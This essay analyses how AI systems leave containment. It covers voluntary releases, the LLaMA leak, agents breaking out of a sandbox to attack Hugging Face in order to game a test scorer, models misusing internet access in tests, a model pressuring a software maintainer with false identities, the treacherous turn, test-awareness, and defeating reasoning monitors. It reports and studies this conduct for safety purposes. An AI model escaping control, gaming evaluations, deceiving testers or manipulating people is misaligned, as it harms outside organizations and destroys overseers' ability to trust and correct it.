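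If OpenAI is only postponing release, its holds on GPT-6.2's successors should shorten when a rival launches, and ordinary customers should gradually get the blocked hacking skills. If it is exercising restraint, the length of a hold should depend on the repair. The strongest evidence for restraint would be OpenAI keeping an important model back for many months while Anthropic sold an equal one. Voice Engine is the nearest precedent, but far less money was at stake. A law could also take the decision away from the company. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for the cancellation but objects to a private company deciding whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

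## Is voluntary release really the usual route?

Developers have kept a few systems back and released many more, so voluntary release is clearly common. The commercial argument's first conclusion is the stronger claim that containment ends this way more often than by persuasion, technical escape, or leak and theft, and testing it requires counting the cases of each.

### What a count needs

Whether voluntary release is the usual route depends on what counts as containment. If only a sealed sandbox counts, many chatbots had left containment before any customer saw them, so their launch did not end it. Under a wider definition that includes any limit on users, tools or network access, every launch is an exit from containment. The wider definition suits the commercial argument better, because any of these limits can reduce a developer's revenue.

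Working out what share of contained systems leaves by each route also requires a list of all of them, including those that never got out. No such list exists, because developers don't announce most of their internal models. The public learned of one OpenAI research model in 2026 only because agents running on it had attacked another company.

Some systems leave containment by more than one route. Suppose Larkfield lets ten university laboratories download its enzyme system, and a student at one of them posts it online. This is a voluntary release if only the first step is counted, and a leak if only the last is. Counting the steps separately, as one release and one leak, loses the least information.

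Whether voluntary release is the usual route also depends on what is counted. If every running copy of a model is a separate case, one incident with hundreds of agents outweighs all the product launches of the past five years, and if every customer who connects an agent to her email is a separate case, there are millions of releases. Counting episodes, in which one developer's system gets past one limit for one reason, avoids both problems.

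### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a large language model, to researchers. CyberScoop reported that Meta approved them case by case and gave them the weights. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link to the model on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Copies spread quickly, and somebody asked Meta to add the link to its GitHub page. Vice called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and stood by its practice of sharing models with researchers.

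Futurism inferred that whoever leaked Meta's LLaMA model most likely had early access. If so, Meta voluntarily ended part of the containment by giving researchers the weights, and a recipient ended the rest without permission. Very little prevented the leak, because every approved researcher held a complete copy. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of leaking a model, the chance that at least one does is 63%. If Meta had kept LLaMA on its own servers, the researchers would have had no weights to post.

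In June 2023 the Office of Senator Hawley (2023) asked Meta how it had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA, and how it was changing its policies now that the model was available without restraint. The following month Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone who accepted the licence. The LLaMA leak had given people this kind of access a few months before Meta chose to provide it.

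### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest technical escape happened in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company tested several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was responsible for most of what followed. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but the sandboxes connected to an internal service that supplied software. The agents found previously unknown flaws in the service that let them reach one another and the internet.

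*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had authorized, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on behalf of METR, one of the groups that OpenAI later admitted as assessors. Their figures are approximate because they did not have every record and relied heavily on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also redact their report, though they say it removed nothing important without acknowledgement.

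The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also gained control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion. OpenAI then stopped the tests and quarantined the research model's weights.

The agents don't seem to have wanted freedom for its own sake. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so they could fool it. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American that the AI had not "gone rogue" but had cheated at what it was asked to do. His point is about motive, and the agents still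 got past a barrier OpenAI had built to stop them.

OpenAI's own choices made the escape much easier. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's instructions and software around the model, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. A monitor that OpenAI already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team over a day before the breach. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company had missed several signs or failed to act on them. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent break the rules by using the internet.

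From then on, OpenAI was running a container that some of its staff had seen fail. That was careless, but the escape was not a voluntary release. OpenAI says that the people who handled an outage in early July did not know what the message board meant, and nobody decided that the agents should go online.

### Escape, or a gate left open?

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models reached the internet and broke into a total of three real organizations. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's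 data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran.

Other developers had the same trouble with Irregular's tests:

- OpenAI reported a case on 4 August, separate from the break-in at Hugging Face.
- Meta said that an error by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, also changed the company's internal systems.
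- Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, as Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported. Google says the model stopped each time it recognized that it had reached a real company.

A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described these cases as "successful efforts by these models to gain unauthorized internet access". Irregular denied any "sandbox escape" in a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular has an obvious interest in how people classify the cases, since a misconfiguration certainly reflects badly on its skill and an escape might too. But it is right that the models didn't get past a barrier to reach the internet, because there was no barrier. The letter's wording fits OpenAI's agents in July much better.

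These cases aren't voluntary releases either, if nobody meant to connect the models. They need a separate category for access given by mistake. If a Larkfield engineer forgets to unplug a network cable and the enzyme system starts sending orders to suppliers, her mistake gave the system access, although the system chose how to use it.

The internet access may not have been simply a mistake. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures for tests that typically used the internet. Irregular argues that models need internet access for a full test of their hacking skills, according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. If its staff had connected a test on purpose while Anthropic believed it was sealed, one gatekeeper would have released the model without telling the other, much as Microsoft did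 with its Bing test in India. Irregular says the access was unintentional, and the setup documents the companies exchanged could show whether that is the full explanation.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a British government test in which the testers voluntarily gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model then took unauthorized actions online.

Anthropic at first described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but withdrew much of that defence in a later assessment. It found that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. These findings matter for judging the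 models, but they don't change the route, because the models used access that was already open.

### Twenty-seven exits

The table below lists well-documented exits from 2019 to November 2026. If a system gained access in several steps, each step counts as one exit. The mistakes in Irregular's tests count as one exit per developer.

| Route | Exits | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary release to the public or paying customers | GPT-2's largest version (2019); ChatGPT (2022); Bing Chat, Claude and Bard (2023); Claude Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) | 8 |
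| Voluntary release to chosen outsiders | LLaMA (2023); Voice Engine (2024); Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 3 |
| Voluntary grant of tools or network access | WebGPT (2021); ChatGPT plugins (2023); Claude's computer use (2024); Operator, Codex, Codex's internet access and ChatGPT agent (2025); Mythos 5 in the British test (2026) | 8 |
| Technical escape | OpenAI's long-running model that posted on GitHub, its agents at Hugging Face, and its agent that got around a network restriction in September (all reported in 2026) | 3 |
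| Gate left open by mistake | Irregular's tests of models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (all reported in 2026) | 4 |
| Leak or theft | LLaMA's weights (2023) | 1 |
| Persuasion | None known | 0 |

Voluntary release accounts for 19 of the 27 entries in the table. That proportion means very little, because the entries are not a random sample. A full list of launches would run to hundreds. The table leaves out internal use, because developers rarely say when it began. It also excludes programs such as Auto-GPT and OpenClaw, whose makers attached tools to models already on sale.

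Some reasonable changes to the rule change the result. If only a system's first exit counts, the LLaMA leak is excluded, because Meta had already given researchers access. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Unless Anthropic had already connected that version to the internet somewhere else, its first exit was a mistake in a test, before the product launch.

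For 2026, the table lists five voluntary exits and seven of other kinds, but it includes every known break-in and only a few of the year's launches. Adding just the four frontier models that Google released in October and November would raise the number of voluntary exits to nine. Which kind is more common in 2026 therefore depends on which launches are included.

The four mistakes are also hard to count. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that all the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue and "are not materially separate incidents", which would make the four mistakes one. Irregular also traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic writes that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. Counting the organizations that the models broke into doesn't resolve how many mistakes there were, because models from several developers attacked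 the same real company, whose web address happened to match a fictional name in the test.

Unreported cases are the larger problem. Google learned of its incidents in late July and told the affected companies, but confirmed them publicly only in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported them. It had seen no need to disclose them because the models had done no damage, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that Irregular has not said how many incidents there were in total. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but few developers are likely to have searched so thoroughly.

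The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the first two disclosures did not "establish an industry pattern". Within two months, Meta and Google had similar cases to report. Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, and Anthropic's first review implies a rate of about one in 23,500. Even at Anthropic's rate, a developer that ran 10,000 similar tests would have a 35% chance of at least one break-in.

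Voluntary release would still lead all the other routes unless there were hundreds of hidden exits. Hundreds of hidden break-ins as serious as these are unlikely, because victims sometimes notice, but it is quite possible that hundreds of trivial escapes went unrecorded, such as an agent reaching a blocked website during a test and doing nothing there. The count of zero cases of persuasion is also less certain than it looks, because someone deceived by an AI may sincerely believe that the decision was her own.

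### Were the released systems ever really contained?

Most of the launches in the table involved systems that their developers thought fairly harmless. A critic could say that such systems never needed containment, and that releasing them ended it only in the trivial sense that launching any product does.

The critic has to apply this standard to the other routes too. If ChatGPT's launch doesn't count, LLaMA's leak shouldn't either, because LLaMA was weak compared with the models of 2026. A stricter count would include only systems whose developers had publicly warned about them before giving outsiders access. The table contains four clear examples: GPT-2, Voice Engine, Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra.

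The developers released all four systems voluntarily, which supports the commercial argument. But in each case the developer delayed the release, limited it or blocked the dangerous skill. None of the developers gave everyone unrestricted access to a system it still considered dangerous.

A developer can also be wrong to believe that a system is harmless. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 showed in Irregular's test. Some launches of seemingly harmless products may therefore have ended needed containment. The critic is right that the many chatbot launches are weak evidence about dangerous systems, but they show how limits on a system's users and tools usually end.

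### Access that a developer can take back

Most voluntary releases leave the model on the developer's own servers, so the developer can still withdraw access. This suggests that the developer has loosened containment without ending it. OpenAI temporarily withdrew ChatGPT's browser in 2023. According to a headline in PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Anthropic disabled a new model after a security directive from the White House. Meta could not withdraw access to LLaMA once its weights were on 4chan.

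The distinction is a good one, but a developer that withdraws access doesn't get everything back. If Larkfield closes its customers' accounts on Tuesday, the customers still have the enzyme designs they downloaded on Monday. The effects of an agent's actions can also outlast its access. Mythos 5's malicious software was available for about an hour before the library hosting it automatically removed it, and by then the 15 systems had run it.

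Customers can also copy some of a model's abilities. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes an attempt to collect enough of Gemini's answers to train a cheaper imitation. An imitation is usually worse than the original, so this is a smaller loss than a leak of the weights, but Google couldn't switch the imitation off.

A developer also has to notice a problem before it can withdraw anything. OpenAI's agents regained internet access on 8 July, and the alarm that led to their discovery came 11 days later. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected the break-ins itself.

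Escapes can be reversible too. OpenAI stopped its agents and kept the research model's weights, so it could prevent further attacks, although it couldn't undo the earlier ones. By contrast, it couldn't recall GPT-2 after voluntarily publishing the weights. If containment ends only when the developer can no longer switch a system off, neither the Hugging Face incident nor ChatGPT's launch ended it.

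Only three entries in the table meet that strict definition: GPT-2's publication, LLaMA's release to researchers, and LLaMA's leak. The first two were voluntary. Developers have since chosen to publish the weights of many other models, with Meta starting with Llama 2, so voluntary release is probably the usual route to irreversible loss of control as well. But a company can charge for access without publishing weights, so commercial pressure explains reversible releases better than irreversible ones.

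### Systems their makers fear

The past frequency of voluntary release may be a poor guide to how dangerous systems leave containment. Suppose that 95 of 100 systems are harmless and go on sale. Of the five dangerous ones, developers release two and the other three escape. Voluntary release then accounts for 97% of all exits but only 40% of exits by dangerous systems, which matter most.

Developers have been more careful with systems they feared, as Anthropic was with Mythos Preview, and this caution means fewer voluntary releases. Agents have also become more capable, which means more escapes. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments.

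Caution could also directly increase the number of escapes, because a system that stays contained for longer has more time to get out. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of escaping in each week of testing. The chance that it has escaped is about 4% after four weeks and 41% after a year. A developer that keeps testing a dangerous system for a year instead of releasing it may prevent a bad release but end up with an escape. It can reduce this risk by running the system less or building a better barrier.

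All seven technical escapes and mistakes in the table became public in 2026, which fits the idea that the balance is changing. However, Anthropic didn't begin its review until that July, after OpenAI's disclosure, and other developers may have had earlier cases they never looked for. Weaker models may also have gone online by mistake and done nothing anyone would notice.

Each of these exits began with a voluntary decision. Meta gave researchers LLaMA's weights, and OpenAI gave its agents powerful computers and reduced safeguards. Supporters of the commercial argument could therefore count both as voluntary releases. But somebody has to provide the computer that any AI system runs on, so by this reasoning no escape could ever count against the claim. OpenAI gave its agents an opportunity to escape when it decided to run a test, but that doesn't mean it released them.

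### Which claim survives?

The evidence clearly supports the claim that voluntary release is common. It also supports calling release the most common route, provided the count covers all systems and treats each new kind of access as an exit. That result would hold even if a fairly large number of escapes went unreported. It is less secure if only first exits are counted, and the public record is too incomplete to give an answer for the most capable models of 2026.

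The claim that dangerous systems will also leave containment through voluntary release is unproven. Developers have opened access to systems they feared, but with restrictions that they have so far largely kept, and in 2026 highly capable models also got online without permission. Four cautious releases are too few to outweigh that. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester has called for federal rules requiring disclosure of frontier model tests. If such rules also covered the number of systems tested and the barriers that held, they would provide much of the missing list.

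## Which persuasion threat models survive

The commercial argument's second conclusion is that people who worry about a persuaded guard are looking in the wrong place. But a guard isn't the only person an AI could influence. Larkfield's enzyme system could cause trouble by influencing people in at least four ways:

- The persuaded guard: the directors have decided to keep the system isolated, and it talks an engineer into connecting it to the internet.
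- The treacherous turn: the system behaves well in every safety test, so the directors choose to sell it, and it starts to do harm once it has customers.
- Attached users: customers grow fond of the system and press Larkfield to keep it running when the company wants to withdraw it.
- Influence after release: the system sways outsiders such as suppliers, officials or voters, either for its own ends or on a customer's orders.

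If developers usually release their systems voluntarily, the threat of an AI persuading a guard to let it out matters less, because the AI doesn't need to persuade anyone. The treacherous turn still works when the developer releases the system for its own commercial reasons. Users can become attached to a system, and it can influence people after release, only if they have access to it, so early and frequent release makes both threats more likely.

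### The persuaded guard

Nobody has documented an AI arguing its way out of containment. The nearest case is probably Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who began talking to the company's chatbot LaMDA in autumn 2021 to check whether it produced hateful language. He came to believe it was sentient. In April 2022 he sent executives a document making that case, and he later found LaMDA a lawyer, which he said it had requested. Two senior people at Google investigated and dismissed his claims. Google put him on leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules and fired him in July.

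LaMDA convinced one of its testers, Blake Lemoine, that it was sentient, but he had no authority to release it and mainly wanted it to be recognized and given a say in experiments. The case is also weak evidence that LaMDA was skilled at persuasion, because in the conversation he published, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and LaMDA agreed. Google released a version of LaMDA to the public, as Bard, only after OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT put it under competitive pressure.

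Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that a developer will voluntarily release a dangerous system. If the developer doesn't, the system has a 20% chance of persuading a guard to let it out. The total chance that the system gets out is 90% plus a fifth of the remaining 10%, or 92%. Perfect guards would lower this by only 2 percentage points.

Suppose the developer is determined to keep the system contained, and the chance of voluntary release is 5%. If the developer does not release it, the system has a one-in-five chance of persuading a guard to let it out. The total chance that it gets out is then 5% plus a fifth of 95%, or 24%, and guards who could not be persuaded would reduce that by 19 percentage points. In general, preventing persuasion reduces the chance by (1 − r) × q, where r is the chance of voluntary release and q is the chance that persuasion succeeds if the developer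 does not release the system.

| Chance of voluntary release | Total chance of getting out | With perfect guards | With half the chance of voluntary release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 90% | 56% |
| 5% | 24% | 5% | 22% |

A reformer who could change only one thing should therefore work on the eager developer's incentives and on the determined developer's guards.

Persuasion can cause most of the harm even if systems rarely get out that way, as long as the most dangerous systems are also the most closely held. Suppose 99 ordinary systems each have a 90% chance of voluntary release, and each would do $1 million of harm if it got out. One closely held system has a 5% chance of voluntary release and would do $10 billion of harm. If each system that isn't released voluntarily has a 20% chance of getting out through persuasion, then persuasion accounts for about 2% of the expected exits and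 76% of the expected harm.

That result depends on a developer as determined as the one in the example, and so far there is little sign of one. In 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic feared a system, they held it back for weeks or months, mostly to repair something, and then released it or a successor. The risk that a system persuades a guard to let it out matters most when no repair is in sight or the law forbids its owner to release it. The 20% figure is equally uncertain, because the AI-box games give no usable estimate. A closely held system would talk to fewer people, which would lower the figure, but it might also be more persuasive.

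### Making guards harder to persuade

The Lemoine case suggests keeping the people who talk to a system separate from the people who can release it. A company can also require two guards to agree before releasing a system. If each has a 20% chance of giving in and they decide independently, the chance that both do is 4%, and the determined developer's risk from persuasion falls from 19 points to 3.8. The second guard adds much less protection if the same argument works on both, or if the first guard vouches for it.

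Training may help too, but a trained guard can still get tired. In Anthropic's experiment with permission requests, testers became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as the number of requests grew. Giving guards fewer requests and shorter shifts may therefore be as useful as teaching them to recognize manipulation.

Another approach is to change the system instead of the guard. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst, that an oracle can always find some answer that would lead people to free it. They then propose two designs that should be safe anyway. The counterfactual oracle removes the motive to persuade:

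1. The owner asks for a number, such as the yield an enzyme will reach in a trial.
2. On a few randomly chosen occasions, nobody reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the trial's result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
3. On all other occasions the oracle gets no reward and shuts down, and only then do people read its answer.

The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 if nobody reads the answer and 0 otherwise, F is the true result and o is the oracle's answer. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², that gives the highest score, on average, to an honest estimate. The oracle would get no reward for persuading a reader to free it, because R is 0 whenever someone reads the answer.

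The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, which may differ from what happens when somebody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. If a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, publishing the prediction raised the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for predictions nobody saw, but not for published ones.

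The low-bandwidth oracle removes the means of persuasion instead. Its owner lets it choose only from a list of answers too short to manipulate anyone. If messages of up to 5 bits are safe, Larkfield could have it pick the best of 32 enzymes. Larkfield could choose among 1,024 enzymes by asking two oracles for 5 bits each, but the two halves could combine into an unsafe message. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow this only if Larkfield can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle.

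Both designs depend on assumptions that may fail. The counterfactual oracle needs an automatic scorer that it can't tamper with, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scorer worked. Both designs also give up most of what customers pay for, since neither oracle can repair a checkout page or act on its own advice. Only developers already determined to contain their systems would accept these limits, but they are also the developers for whom a persuaded guard is a serious risk.

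### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considered a plan to keep an AI in a box, watch how it behaves, and release it if it seems friendly. He objected that an unfriendly AI would have the same reason to behave well in the box as a friendly one, because good behaviour would get it released. He called the later change in its behaviour a treacherous turn.

In a treacherous turn, the AI doesn't have to argue with anyone. Larkfield's directors already want to sell their system and need only the reassurance that the tests provide. This still counts as persuasion if accurate test results would have stopped the sale, but to outsiders it would look exactly like an ordinary launch. The absence of known cases of persuasion is therefore much weaker evidence against treacherous turns than against an AI persuading its guards to release it.

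A deliberate treacherous turn requires a model to recognize a test, behave better because of it, and do so in order to gain access. There is good evidence that models can recognize tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. When a randomly chosen test was compared with a randomly chosen real conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's best models, rated the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored 92%.

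Later models seem better at recognizing tests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, his review of Google's documents on the frontier model it announced in September 2026, reports that Argon does so much more often than earlier Gemini models did. He finds mixed evidence on how much this affects its behaviour. He quotes a passage in which Argon decides against hijacking a compiler (a program that turns code into runnable software) because "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper." Argon did the right thing, but the reason it gave would carry little weight if it thought nobody was watching.

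There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained the model o3 not to act covertly against its instructions, and its rate of covert actions across their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often that it was being tested. When the researchers manipulated this reasoning, awareness of being tested reduced covert actions and unawareness increased them. They could not rule out that greater awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

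Researchers usually measure whether a model recognizes a test by looking for places where it writes that it may be in one, which misses any suspicion it doesn't write down. Anthropic's alignment researchers chose the main examples for a 2026 audit from transcripts without such remarks, but warned that this was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

Evidence that a model has behaved well in order to be released is much harder to find. Anthropic's pre-release checks failed to reveal how badly Mythos 5 could behave, but tests can miss a problem without any deception by the model. A model may also behave well in tests because training rewarded good behavior in situations that looked like tests. Such a model could be just as harmful after release as one that had planned to get released.

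The calculation about guards can also include deceptive test results. Suppose a developer releases 90% of the systems that pass its tests and 5% of those that fail, and a dangerous system has a 50% chance of passing. The chance that the developer voluntarily releases the dangerous system is then 47.5%. If the system can also persuade a guard one time in five, its total chance of getting out is 58%. Perfect guards would reduce that total to 47.5%. Better tests that the dangerous system passes only 10% of the time would reduce it to 31%, even with the original guards.

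A defender who takes the treacherous turn seriously should make tests harder to recognize, look at evidence other than behaviour, and keep watching after release. According to OpenAI's November post on managing frontier risk, the company studies how easily its monitors can spot bad intentions in a model's written reasoning. It also monitors frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of the company's computing. Monitoring may become less reliable, since Mowshowitz reports that Argon can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, though it then performs worse on hard tasks.

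### Users who want a system kept

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. The company said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model on a given day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. By then, several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to a relative's suicide. Users were defending a model whose safety was in dispute, although OpenAI had first removed it to simplify the product, not to protect anyone.

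The first campaign shows that users can, within days, get a developer to reverse its decision to withdraw a system. It doesn't show how much of the pressure came from affection for GPT-4o, because some subscribers preferred its writing or had built their work around it. The second shows that this pressure is limited once few customers remain.

People can become attached to an AI that isn't scheming to win them over. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users excessively, and partly blamed training that gave too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings. Training a model to win approval tends to produce one that people like, and they will object when it is withdrawn.

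This threat model fits the commercial argument because the developer profits from the attachment. In the decision rule, customers' attachment raises B, the developer's gain from keeping the system available. Better guards and tests would not change that. A developer could instead stop rewarding models for flattery and announce a retirement date at launch, so that users know the product is temporary. A regulator could require the developer to withdraw a dangerous system whatever its customers want.

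### Persuading everyone else

The best evidence on how well AI persuades comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers came from several British and American institutions, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. Three of the experiments followed the same procedure:

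1. A participant rated how far they agreed with one of ten British policy proposals, on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. A computer assigned them at random to chat by text with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that discussed something unpolitical. Nobody told them whether their partner was human.
3. After a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, the participant rated the proposal again.

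The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers earned £140 an hour. The AI still beat every group:

| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the unpolitical chat | AI's lead over them |
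|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them. The debaters could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their small improvement was not statistically significant, and they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Its conversations then contained about 12 checkable factual claims instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

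In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, though their firm had raised money for that charity for seven years.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. By then, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

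These results are strong evidence that an AI can sway the public for a while, but much weaker evidence about guards. The participants were paid strangers with little to lose by changing their minds, whereas a guard has a job to keep and instructions to refuse. Moving someone 13 points on a scale is also much easier than getting them to break a rule. The effect fades, but that gives a guard little protection, because a guard has to be persuaded only long enough to release the AI, while a voter has to stay persuaded until election day. The experiment with short, slow messages suggests that limiting what an AI can write to its guards would help, even if the limit is far looser than 5 bits.

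Models also differ in how readily they try to persuade people of harmful things. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025 several leading models tried almost every time when researchers asked them to argue for controversial or conspiratorial claims, but less often on plainly harmful topics. In later tests the GPT and Claude models improved, while Gemini got worse. A customer who wants to manipulate people can choose whichever model complies, so one developer's restraint does limited good.

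### The maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI put pressure on a real person who was guarding something. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Agents took 19 unauthorized actions online in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

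In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or specifically forbidden it to. In some runs, an error in the instructions led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but other agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed. AISI's technical paper, in a passage quoted by Willison, calls it uncertain whether Mythos 5 understood that the maintainer was real. A model that has learned to suspect tests everywhere may act recklessly toward real people because it thinks they are part of a test.

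The case shows that a current model will try to manipulate a human gatekeeper to finish a task, without any wish for freedom. It wasn't an escape attempt, because the maintainer was guarding a piece of software rather than the AI's container. The maintainer could also examine the code directly, while an engineer who hears that a disaster will follow unless she connects a cable may have nothing comparable to check. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

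To protect outsiders, they should therefore be given ways to check claims and identities, and the developer should be given a reason to stop such behaviour at the source. AISI plans tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. But restricting the network may conflict with the defence against treacherous turns. AISI allowed internet access to make its tests realistic, and a model may more easily recognize a test without it.

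### What the safety frameworks cover

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. The company had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk (Fortune, 2025). In 2024 it rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low for the other three.

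The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dropped persuasion from its tracked categories. OpenAI said it would deal with the risk through its Model Spec (a public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Four months later, users campaigned to bring back GPT-4o. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI was still judging Astra under the 2025 version.

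OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. One value is human agency, which includes helping users make their own decisions. OpenAI admitted that its current models don't yet fully live up to the new text. Such a guideline may make models less manipulative, but it doesn't set a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI must stop a launch.

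Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a critical level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The current version of its framework, 3.1 from April 2026, keeps the level but labels it exploratory. A model reaches it if the model can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind tests for this in experiments with human participants, measuring how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries, with and without explicit instructions to do so. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on manipulation. According to the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching thresholds for cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading oversight, but the summary does not include manipulation among them.

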